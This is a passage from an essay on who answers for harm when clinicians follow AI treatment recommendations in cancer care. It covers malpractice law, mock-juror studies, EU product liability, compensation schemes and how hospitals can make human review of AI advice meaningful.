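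Lang and colleagues describe a case they call the "deferential radiologist". A radiologist looks at an X-ray and suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has perhaps disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment starts too late. Without the AI system, the radiologist would have trusted his own correct judgement.

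Bleher and Braun imagine a case involving a "digital tumour board", a proposed system for breast cancer. It learns from doctors' past decisions and scores surgery, radiotherapy and drug treatment for each patient. In their case, it recommends surgery instead of radiotherapy for a woman whose health makes an operation risky. The doctor disagrees, but in her experience the system has always been right, so she follows the recommendation and the patient suffers serious harm.

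The second doctor seems less excusable than the radiologist. The radiologist deferred on how to read an image, where he had good evidence that the system was better. If the second doctor knew what made surgery dangerous, she had a reason to doubt this recommendation, however good the system's record was. She should at least have checked whether the system had taken her patient's health into account. Her case looks more like ordinary negligence than a gap in responsibility.

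Bleher and Braun also consider a harder version in which the doctor does nothing wrong, but the system's training data are biased against patients like hers. The developers, the hospital and the doctors whose past decisions supplied the data have all contributed. Bleher and Braun call this a "diffusion" of responsibility, because too many people could be responsible. The diffusion becomes a responsibility gap if each of them leaves responsibility to the others.

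### Is there really a gap?

Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. As Giubilini explains his view, people who use an opaque system help to cause the result, and they should consider its opacity before using it. Human decisions can be opaque too, as when a doctor has a bias she doesn't know about, and patients still expect her to answer for her decisions. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci similarly holds that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the outcome.

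The philosopher Alex London points out that medicine already relies on drugs and clinical impressions that nobody can fully explain. He therefore cares more about whether tests have shown a system to be accurate than about whether anyone can explain how it works.

Lang and colleagues reply that this assumes current medical standards are good enough, which is part of the dispute. They also think that causing a harm isn't sufficient for moral responsibility, and that it would be strange to give the radiologist all the blame for a judgement he reached with the AI system just because the system can't be blamed for its share.

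Separating blame from answerability, roughly as Giubilini suggests, resolves much of this disagreement. The radiologist is answerable, in Kiener's sense, because he had a duty to protect his patient and his decision helped to cause her death. He can give a good answer, which is that he used a tool more accurate than he was. It would be unfair to blame him, so there may be a gap in blame even though there is none in answerability.

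This supports the argument for keeping a clinician involved, since she can answer the patient's family even if the system is opaque. But it weakens the argument for letting her decide, because a hospital that used the system without a radiologist could give the family the same answer.

### Taking responsibility together

Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved voluntarily take on the missing responsibility and divide it among themselves. They distinguish four tasks that an opaque system makes difficult.

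| Task | Who should take it on | What it could mean for the violin maker |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating errors | The developer | Finding out how well the predictions hold for patients over 70 |
| Explaining recommendations | The hospital and its clinicians | Telling him that the system didn't consider his work |
| Answering for harm afterwards | The hospital and its clinicians | Apologising and helping with his losses |
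| Preventing a repetition | The developer | Making the system ask patients about their work |

Their reason is that all these people chose to make or use the system, knowing it would sometimes be wrong in ways they couldn't see. They accepted the risk of errors on patients' behalf, though they are not to blame for each one. Lang and colleagues imagine the radiologist telling the patient that he relied on technology that is rarely wrong, that this caused her grave harm, and that he is sorry he failed her.

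The division of tasks is sensible because it gives each task to those best able to do it. The voluntary part is weaker, because a hospital worried about lawsuits has little reason to speak up if, as Lang and colleagues say, refusing to take responsibility would be wrong but not blameworthy. If the radiologist was answerable all along, the family can demand an explanation without waiting for him to volunteer.

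Sharing responsibility also risks diffusing it. Bleher and Braun compare this to the bystander effect, in which nobody helps because everybody expects someone else to. The violin maker could ask his oncologist about the recommendation, be told to ask the hospital, and then hear from the hospital that only the developer knows. Smith and colleagues want developers and clinicians to agree on criteria for dividing responsibility before anyone uses the system. The agreement should also name one person who must reply to the patient, regardless of who made the mistake.

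### Is it right to accept more harm so that someone can answer?

The argument is hardest to defend when a clinician's review makes outcomes worse. In the earlier example, the AI system was wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and review raised the number of wrong treatments to about 73. If a hospital requires that review so that every patient has a clinician who can answer for the decision, about 23 more of those 1,000 patients get the wrong treatment.

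Omeljančiuk and colleagues appear willing to accept this. They hold that an AI system's greater accuracy creates a duty to consult it but not to defer to it, and that the clinician's moral agency takes priority over any demand that undermines it. They don't say how much harm would be too much. Lang and colleagues, by contrast, think that the more an AI system outperforms people, the stronger the moral reason to defer to it. They would have people take responsibility for the errors that remain.

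A patient may choose an oncologist who can be held responsible for the decision, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, but a hospital that requires review for everyone makes that choice for patients who would rather have the better odds. Defenders of review could point to the courts, where most people would want a judge to hear the evidence and give reasons, even if a computer program could identify the guilty slightly more accurately. But a court can imprison someone against his will and has to justify that to him, whereas a patient has come to get better and can refuse what the hospital offers.

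Answerability is also a reason against harmful review. One of the 23 might ask the oncologist why she overruled the AI system. If she knows that her overrides do more harm than good, and she had no special reason to doubt this recommendation, she can't give a good answer. It would be absurd to tell him that she did it so that somebody could answer to him.

A clinician whose hospital requires her to follow an AI system's predictions could still be responsible for much of the decision. She could check that the system had the right patient's results, explain its recommendation and find out whether the patient wants what it is designed to achieve. Omeljančiuk and colleagues object that a clinician who can't decline a recommendation can't reasonably be accountable for its consequences. That is true of the prediction, and the hospital would have to answer for requiring her to follow it.

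The harm at stake depends on the decision. When a dose of capecitabine could kill a patient with a DPYD variant, he has far more reason to want the right dose than to want someone who can explain a wrong one. A hospital should use whichever arrangement leads to fewer such mistakes. The violin maker's choice between capecitabine alone and the combination is different, because both are acceptable and the better one depends partly on how much he values the use of his hands. No accuracy figure shows that he would be worse off if an oncologist judged his case with him, and the oncologist could explain the reasons for the decision.

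## Who answers when a recommendation is followed and the patient is harmed?

Suppose the violin maker's oncologist accepts the AI system's recommendation, and the violin maker takes capecitabine with oxaliplatin for three months. A year later, he still can't feel whether a piece of spruce is thin enough. He wants an explanation and payment for the work he has lost. To win compensation in court, he usually has to show that somebody was at fault or that a product was defective, and that this caused the damage.

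### What each party knew and controlled

| Party | What it knew or could have found out | What it controlled | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist | His age and test results, the drug's effect on nerves, and his trade if she asked | The prescription, the conversation with him, and stopping the drug early | Giving oxaliplatin to a man who would have refused it |
| Hospital | How often its oncologists accept the system's advice, and how long they spend on each case | The purchase, local testing, staffing, and the rules for overriding the system | Rushed reviews, and use on patients for whom nobody had tested the system |
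| Developer | The training data, the facts the system ignores, and its results by age group | The design, the warnings and the updates | Errors in the software, and the missing question about his work |
| Regulator | What the developer submitted, and later reports of harm | Whether and on what terms the developer could sell the system | The sale of a badly tested system |

Possibly nobody did anything wrong. Oxaliplatin injures some patients' nerves even when it was a sensible choice and they had accepted the risk.

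If the oncologist never asked the patient about his work, most of the fault is hers. She knew what the drug does to fingers, and she could have learned with one question how much that mattered to him. The developer may share the fault, because it could have made the system ask the same question.

The regulator had the least influence on the violin maker's prescription, and in the United States it may never have reviewed the system. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption therefore assumes that the oncologist has enough time and information to check. The violin maker would also struggle to sue the regulator, because US law largely protects federal agencies from claims over policy judgements.

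### How different facts would shift the fault

Suppose the system had recommended five times the usual dose of oxaliplatin. A competent oncologist would see that something was wrong and refuse unless she found a very good reason for the dose. If she gave it anyway, she would carry most of the fault, though the developer would have to explain why its system recommended it. A recommendation for three months of the usual combination gives no such warning, so even a careful doctor could miss an error behind it.

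Whether the clinician could have seen the flaw also matters. If the screen gave the patient's age as 51 instead of 71, she could have noticed in seconds. But suppose an update had made the system treat patients over 70 as if they would benefit as much as younger ones. The screen would show the right age, and the reasons given would cite a real guideline. She could hardly have found that error from one case, whereas the developer could have found it by testing the update on older patients.

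The violin maker would still have to prove that the hidden flaw existed, and the evidence for that depends partly on what the system records. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency-care agent that logs a probability for every option at each step. Reviewers can remove or replace a test result and run the case again. In four cases where the agent was confident but wrong, the researchers traced each decision to a single imaging report. With a similar log, an expert witness could change the violin maker's age to 51 and see whether the recommendation became more favourable to oxaliplatin. One reason for the law to require such a log is that a developer that keeps none makes its own errors harder to prove.

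If the hospital allowed two minutes per case, it bears much of the fault, because it set that limit and could have changed it. In two minutes, the oncologist could check the patient's age and cancer stage, but she couldn't find out what he did for a living and discuss what numb fingers would mean for him. She still bears some of the fault, because she could have postponed the prescription, and giving oxaliplatin without mentioning nerve damage is poor care however long the queue is.

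The oncologist may have disagreed with the recommendation but followed it anyway. If she was free to refuse, she is more at fault than a colleague who believed the AI was right, because she gave the patient a treatment she believed was wrong for him. If the hospital punished doctors for overriding the AI, it shares the fault. A note in the patient's record saying that she preferred capecitabine alone would help to prove that the hospital pressured her, but it would also prove that she acted against her own judgment.

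*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper from a surgeons' society, treats this as a question of "decision ownership". Surgeons clearly own their decisions today, but the paper raises the question of who else might be responsible when a surgeon acts on flawed AI advice.

### What US malpractice law protects

In the United States, an injured patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to doctors who receive AI recommendations. It distinguishes eight cases by whether the AI recommended standard care, whether the recommendation was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it.

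| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor's response | Outcome | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Standard | Yes | Rejects | Harm | Yes |
| Standard | No | Follows | Harm | No |
| Standard | No | Rejects | Good | No |
| Non-standard | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Non-standard | Yes | Rejects | Harm | No |
| Non-standard | No | Follows | Harm | Yes |
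| Non-standard | No | Rejects | Good | No |

A doctor is probably liable only if she gives non-standard care and the patient is harmed, whatever the AI recommended. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the conclusion that the safest way to use medical AI is therefore "as a confirmatory tool". A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits would accept the AI's advice when it matches what she would have done anyway. The law thus discourages doctors from using AI to find treatments better than the usual ones, which might be its most valuable use.

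This could change if competent doctors come to rely on AI routinely. Following a non-standard recommendation might then count as standard care, and rejecting it might count as negligence. US courts will probably take longer to treat rejection as negligence, because they often protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession, even an old-fashioned one.

Many writers describe the doctor's position as a double bind. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues make the strongest claim, that US physicians bear responsibility whether they follow harmful advice or ignore helpful advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says more cautiously that a clinician "may be liable" in either case. Under the scheme from 2019, the bind seems narrower, because a doctor who gives standard care should be safe in both situations. She is exposed to liability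 when the standard is unclear, or when jurors hold her disagreement with the AI against her regardless of legal doctrine.

The violin maker's oncologist has more protection than most because both of his chemotherapy options are standard. She will have given accepted care whether she follows the AI and his fingers go numb, or rejects its advice, prescribes capecitabine alone and his cancer returns.

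He would find it much harder to prove what caused a relapse than what caused the numbness. Oxaliplatin is almost certainly the cause of lasting nerve damage that follows it. But in MOSAIC, 41.1% of stage III patients who didn't receive it had relapsed or died within five years, compared with 33.6% of those who did. So the drug would have spared only about 18% of the patients who relapsed or died without it (7.5 ÷ 41.1), and probably fewer at his age. US courts generally ask whether negligence more likely than not caused the harm, and 18% is far below half. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance, but elsewhere he would probably lose. Fear of being sued therefore gives an oncologist a small reason to leave out oxaliplatin, whether or not the patient would want it.

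The patient's best claim for the damage to his fingers may be about what he was told, rather than which drug was right. Doctors must tell patients about the important risks and alternatives. If nobody warned him about nerve damage or mentioned capecitabine alone as an option, he could sue over that failure even though the prescription was reasonable. He would generally have to show that he would have chosen differently with proper information, and his trade would be strong evidence of that.

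### Suing the hospital or the developer

A US hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable for their negligence if it presented them as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that. In either case, the patient must first show that the oncologist was negligent.

The patient could also sue the hospital for its own negligence. US hospitals have a duty to check the competence of the doctors they admit to their staff and to supervise them. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI system that a hospital bought without testing, or to a two-minute limit that made supervision impossible. The argument is plausible, but courts have barely begun to consider it.

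The developer is harder to hold liable, because US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product and a developer can argue that it warned the doctor, who then made her own decision. Sara Gerke, who wrote the 2019 article with Price and Cohen, told Medical Economics (2025) that physicians and hospitals carry the burden of liability under current law. Contracts can increase that burden through indemnity clauses, in which a hospital agrees to pay the developer's legal costs and damages if a patient sues.

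### What mock jurors make of it

In the United States, juries often decide whether a physician acted reasonably, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge physicians who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

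In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023. They also surveyed 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings favour the physician.

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
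|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Gave the non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Gave the non-standard dose against the AI's advice | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

The first two rows describe the same dose and injury, but Americans surveyed in 2020 rated the physician 1.2 points lower if the AI had disagreed with her. They also rated a physician who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice slightly higher than one who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice. Legal doctrine, as Price and colleagues describe it, would instead favor the physician who gave the standard dose.

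The effect had shrunk by 2023. The same comparison of the first two rows gave a difference of only 0.4 points among Americans, and the ratings in the middle two rows no longer differed significantly in any group. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the overall pattern survived, but disagreeing with the AI counted against the physician much less than before. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two surveys may have recruited different kinds of participants.

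Studies of radiologists suggest a larger penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient when AI had detected a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, and 78.7% did when the missed abnormality was lung cancer. Both figures were higher than when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

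A bleed that a clinician missed and the AI found is easier to judge in court than a choice of chemotherapy, because everyone knows the bleed was there. If the violin maker's cancer returns after his oncologist rejects the AI's recommendation of oxaliplatin, the relapse doesn't show that the AI was right, although a lawyer could make it look that way to a jury.

Jurors also seem to care how the doctor reached her decision. In a 2026 experiment by some of the same researchers, nearly three-quarters of mock jurors thought a radiologist who read a scan once had failed in her duty of care. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the share fell to 53% when she had read it twice, even though she made the same mistake. An oncologist with two minutes per case doesn't have time to protect herself with a second reading.

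None of these participants sat through a trial, heard opposing experts or argued with other jurors. Most malpractice cases settle before a jury decides them, but the experiments still matter because lawyers negotiate settlements based on what they expect a jury to do.

### What had reached the courts by late 2026

Courts had given little guidance by November 2026. Bettelheim cites experts who say there are few established precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. No reported judgment seems to have divided the fault for an AI recommendation about cancer treatment. Most known disputes are at an early stage or concern other uses of AI.

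TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, added AI features in 2021. Two patients who later had strokes have sued over injuries to an artery that supplies the brain, and one claims that the system gave her surgeon the wrong position. The company's owner says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over blacked-out parts of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة* ("When medical AI reaches the courtroom"). The ruling didn't find the company at fault, but a patient can't prove a hidden flaw without access to such documents.

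In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports this, citing an opinion article from September 2026 that does not give the outcomes of the claims.

A lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a patient who consulted ChatGPT without a doctor. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, asked it about his dizzy spells and claims it told him they were not dangerous. He later went to hospital with a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* reports that he accuses the company of negligence and practising medicine without authorisation, while OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. If an AI system prescribed chemotherapy without a clinician's judgement, its developer couldn't easily argue that the system wasn't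 intended for treatment, and couldn't blame the oncologist either.

### The European Union's new rules for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 law, will make it easier to sue developers. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Older products stay under the old rules, but a system that a hospital bought in 2025 could come under the new ones if a later update changes it substantially.

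The directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud. A patient must prove that the product was defective, that he was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm, but he doesn't have to prove that the developer was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update, or by its failure to supply a safety update, while it still controls the product.

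Several provisions make hidden flaws easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence if the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that there was a defect, or that it caused the harm, once the patient has shown that this is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It may also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

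These rules could help the violin maker if an update had made the system misjudge patients over 70, but probably not if the system worked as intended and recommended a regimen that guidelines support. A drug isn't defective just because it has a known side effect, and the same should apply to software that recommends the drug. Developers may also argue that a recommendation is only information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. That argument looks weak for software that calculates advice for one patient, but courts haven't settled it.

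Mistakes by the oncologist or the hospital in providing care stay under national law and aren't covered by the directive. Bleher and Braun explain that in Germany the head physician is legally responsible for the department, and the hospital's management for staff and equipment. The treating doctor can still be sued personally for malpractice. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people prove fault in claims involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

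### What US oncologists thought in 2023

*Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 204 US oncologists conducted between November 2022 and July 2023. When asked who should be responsible for legal problems arising from medical AI, 90.7% chose developers, 47.1% physicians and 43.1% hospitals, with more than one choice allowed. The survey began two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and over half of the respondents had no training in AI, so it records what oncologists thought before most had used a language model.

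Most of the oncologists surveyed thought the party that US patients find hardest to sue should be held responsible. This may be self-interest, but it is also a reasonable view of who controls a hidden flaw. Still, 76.5% thought oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, although only 27.9% were confident that they could tell how representative a model's data were.

Of the oncologists surveyed, 81.4% thought patients should consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions, but only 56.4% thought so for diagnostic decisions. Oncologists without AI training were more likely to want consent for treatment.

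The survey then described an approved AI model that chose a different regimen from the one the oncologist had planned. The most common response, from 36.8%, was to present both options and let the patient decide. Oncologists at academic centres were more likely than others to switch to the AI's choice. Presenting both options would suit the violin maker, as long as his oncologist explains the trade-off and doesn't just tell him that the model chose differently. His agreement wouldn't excuse her for offering an unreasonable regimen.

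Other doctors seem more resigned to being held responsible. In focus groups described by Medical Economics, 18 American and European surgeons generally accepted that they remain ultimately responsible when they use AI. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* (2026), a national survey in Luxembourg, found that oncologists there still tend to see the physician as liable, and warns that this could make them hesitant or defensive.

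### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human. Smith and colleagues apply the phrase to clinicians.

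One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and left the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They lost control and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argued that blaming them drew attention away from the automation that had left them badly prepared.

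An oncologist who signs thirty orders in five minutes could end up in the same position. The hospital decided how many orders she must sign and the developer decided what the screen shows, but her name is on the prescription. Research suggests that people would blame her first. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this is because people believe the human operator controls how the technology is used.

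The other parties also have an interest in maintaining that belief. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that developers, hospitals and regulators can each shift responsibility elsewhere because there is no agreed definition of an "agentic" system. A company can advertise a system as autonomous to win customers, then, if a patient sues, claim that it only makes recommendations.

But a clinician who gets the blame isn't always a crumple zone. The violin maker's oncologist could have asked about his work and warned him about his fingers, so it's fair to blame her for not doing that. She shouldn't be blamed for an update that misjudged patients over 70, since she could neither see the flaw nor correct it. The term "crumple zone" is useful for identifying blame that exceeds a person's control, but it can also become an excuse for careless doctors.

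### Who should pay?

Shared liability would divide compensation according to each party's fault. The AMA moved in this direction in October 2026 with a framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets clauses that protect vendors at their customers' expense (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

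Suppose a court awards the violin maker $500,000 and finds the oncologist 20% at fault, the hospital 30% and the developer 50%. This division seems fair, but he may have to prove his case against three defendants who all blame one another. If the developer has gone bankrupt, he will receive only $250,000 in places where each defendant pays no more than its own share. Requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, as the AMA demands, would help him recover the rest.

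*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the AMA also asked for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Shielding doctors from liability for hidden flaws would be fair to them, but it would leave the patient worse off unless the developer or the hospital has to pay instead. If the shield also covered an oncologist who ignored the wrong age on her screen, oncologists would lose a good reason to check.

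Under enterprise liability, the hospital or health system would pay for all negligent harm involving its AI, and could then try to recover money from the developer. The patient would need to sue only one organisation, and the hospital would have a stronger reason to give its oncologists enough time for each case. Suppose an extra eight minutes per case costs $30 and, for every 1,000 patients, prevents one injury that would lead to $100,000 in compensation. Without the extra time, the hospital saves $30,000. It keeps that saving if the oncologist's own insurer pays the compensation, but if the hospital has to pay, it loses $70,000 overall.

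That incentive depends on patients making claims. If only one in five injured patients made one, the hospital's expected bill would fall to $20,000, and rushing the oncologist would again be cheaper. Enterprise liability also gives a hospital a financial reason to forbid overrides if it thinks they lead to more claims, even when a patient has good reason to want something other than the recommended treatment.

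No-fault compensation would pay injured patients from a fund without anyone having to prove who was to blame. It suits injuries caused by hidden flaws in an AI system, because a patient could receive money even when nobody can fairly be held responsible. New Zealand and Sweden run such schemes for medical injuries in general. Since nobody has to admit fault, doctors and developers may also be more willing to explain what went wrong. But a fund gives them little financial reason to prevent the next injury unless those with worse records pay more into it. It also doesn't guarantee the patient an explanation.

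A fund must decide which injuries to cover. New Zealand excludes injuries that are an ordinary consequence of treatment, and Sweden largely limits cover to avoidable injuries. Lasting nerve damage is a known risk of oxaliplatin, so if the violin maker accepted that risk, either scheme might reject his claim. A more generous fund could pay him because an AI system had recommended the drug, but it would then be hard to justify paying nothing to a patient with the same injury whose oncologist had chosen oxaliplatin without AI.

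## What must oversight include to be more than a signature?

Compensation, whoever pays it, comes too late to save the violin maker's fingers. Oversight should stop the wrong treatment before he receives it, and an oncologist who signs thirty orders in five minutes can't do that. Philosophers and lawyers call oversight that makes a real difference "meaningful human control."

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people wanted humans to stay in charge of attacks but disagreed about what that required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

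A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. One program that fails this condition learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An AI system that recommends oxaliplatin for nearly everyone with stage III colon cancer could have the same defect. It might be right for most patients, yet recommend the drug regardless of whether a patient's work depends on his sense of touch, which oxaliplatin can damage.

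A hospital can test for this by entering two otherwise identical versions of the violin maker's case, one with his real trade and one listing him as a retired teacher, and checking whether the final prescription differs. The test should cover the oncologist as well as the software, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system. If the software ignores his trade but the oncologist always asks about it and changes the order when it matters, the system passes.

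The tracing condition, as quoted in the interview study *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, requires a system's actions to be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs or uses it. Roughly, that person must know how the system can affect patients and accept that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

In principle, a system could meet these conditions for meaningful human control with no doctor involved, because the reasons it tracks can be those of its designers or of lawmakers. It could also serve bad aims, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard such control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient. Medicine has no agreed version of the idea. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) found 42 health-related publications that used the term, 28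 of which discussed it in only one or two paragraphs. A hospital therefore has to work out for itself what control requires in a cancer clinic.

### Five conditions a hospital can check

An oncologist who reviews AI recommendations needs time, information, competence, the authority to refuse, and freedom from any penalty for refusing.

Review time is the easiest requirement to check, because the software can log how long each case stays open. If the median is ten seconds, clinicians aren't properly reviewing at least half the cases. A longer time doesn't prove that a clinician thought about the case, since she may have been on the telephone.

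The doctor's screen should show the facts the system used, any that were missing, the reasonable alternatives and the system's confidence in its answer. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of a program that assigns a 52% probability that a bone marrow cell is a plasma cell, a type that doctors count to diagnose the blood cancer myeloma. If the screen shows only "plasma cell", the doctor can't tell that the probability was barely above half. The confidence figure must also be calibrated, which means that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A written explanation is a poor substitute because, as İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, different methods of explaining a model can disagree about the same prediction.

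Competence means knowing both the disease and the system's weaknesses. A hospital could measure it by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows is wrong, while blocking the order from reaching the pharmacy. If oncologists approve most of these test cases, their review isn't protecting patients. Regular practice at choosing treatments without AI would help prevent deskilling.

A doctor has the authority to refuse an AI recommendation only if her refusal takes effect. The hospital can check this by looking up the last fifty refusals to see how many changed the order and how long that took. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that departing from a recommendation should be as easy as accepting it, and they criticise software that moves on automatically when a doctor agrees but requires a justification when she disagrees. At the end of a long clinic, an extra form may be enough to make a doctor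 accept a treatment she would otherwise have refused.

A hospital that rewards oncologists for the number of patients they see indirectly penalises them for refusing the AI's advice, because refusing takes longer than signing. The hospital still has good reason to examine refusals, since some replace sound advice with worse. It can do this fairly by examining acceptances at the same rate, so that oncologists don't attract attention just by disagreeing. If an oncologist's refusals keep harming patients, the hospital should treat this like any other problem with a doctor's competence.

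### Eighty recommendations a day

Suppose an AI system makes 80 treatment recommendations a day, and a proper review takes 12 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 16 hours, the full working day of two oncologists who see no patients. If the system refers only the 15% with the lowest confidence to an oncologist, reviewing those 12 cases takes 2.4 hours. But if 3% of the other 68 recommendations are wrong, about two patients a day, or about 500 over 250 working days, receive a wrong recommendation that no clinician has seen.

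If a hospital instead spread the same 2.4 hours across all 80 cases, each would get less than two minutes. The hospital could claim that a clinician had reviewed every case, but she would hardly have had time to learn any patient's occupation.

Bao and colleagues, who built the emergency-care agent that logs its probabilities, tested selective review on the old records of 546 emergency patients. The agent left the 269 diagnoses it was most confident in unreviewed, and 265 of them were right. It flagged the other 277 for review, and these contained 67 of its 71 errors. At 80 cases a day, the same split would mean about eight hours of daily review and roughly three unreviewed errors every five days.

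Even when a case is flagged, the clinician still has to notice the error. If a reviewer, as before, corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers, reviewing all 546 cases would reduce the number of errors from 71 to about 59, while reviewing only the flagged half would reduce it to about 48. Full review does worse because the AI's confident answers contain so few errors that she would introduce more than she corrected. Selective review can therefore be safer than full review as well as less work, though a reviewer who rarely changed correct answers would leave the fewest errors by reviewing every case.

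This works only if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Bao and colleagues tested that by hiding the patients' histories. The agent's overall accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%, but it also kept fewer cases, 35%, and diagnosed 97.5% of those correctly. When the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, it kept just 4% of the cases and was wrong in about one in six of them. Its confidence was a useful warning of error, but a less reliable one when the evidence was misleading.

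Unlike a diagnosis, which has a right answer, the violin maker's choice depends partly on what he values. An AI system might be 95% sure, correctly, that the combination is the guideline's first choice. His case would then be one of the 68 that nobody reviews. To protect him, the hospital needs a rule that sends a case to an oncologist whenever guidelines allow more than one regimen, however confident the system is. If that raised the share of cases reviewed from 15% to 40%, the reviews would take 6.4 hours a day.

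Fixed rules in the ordering software can prevent some deadly errors without relying on a clinician's attention, and they work equally well on the first and the eightieth case of the day. For example, a rule can block capecitabine until the patient's DPYD result is on file and shows that they can take the drug.

### What each design catches and misses

Hospitals can arrange oversight in several ways, and each leaves different errors in place.

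| Design | What it catches | What it misses | Clinician's time for 80 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician judges before seeing the AI's answer | AI errors that she wouldn't make herself | Errors that both make; good advice that she dismisses | 16 hours or more |
| The AI checks the clinician's decision | Her slips, such as a missing test or a wrong dose | Errors that both make; warnings that she ignores | 16 hours or more |
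| The clinician reviews only uncertain cases | Errors that the AI has doubts about | Errors that the AI makes confidently | 2.4 hours if the AI passes on 15% |
| The clinician reviews only on appeal | Treatment that a patient or nurse recognises as wrong | Errors that nobody at the bedside can see | 12 minutes per appeal |
| Auditors examine the whole system | Patterns across many patients | The harm to patients already treated | Depends on the size of the sample |

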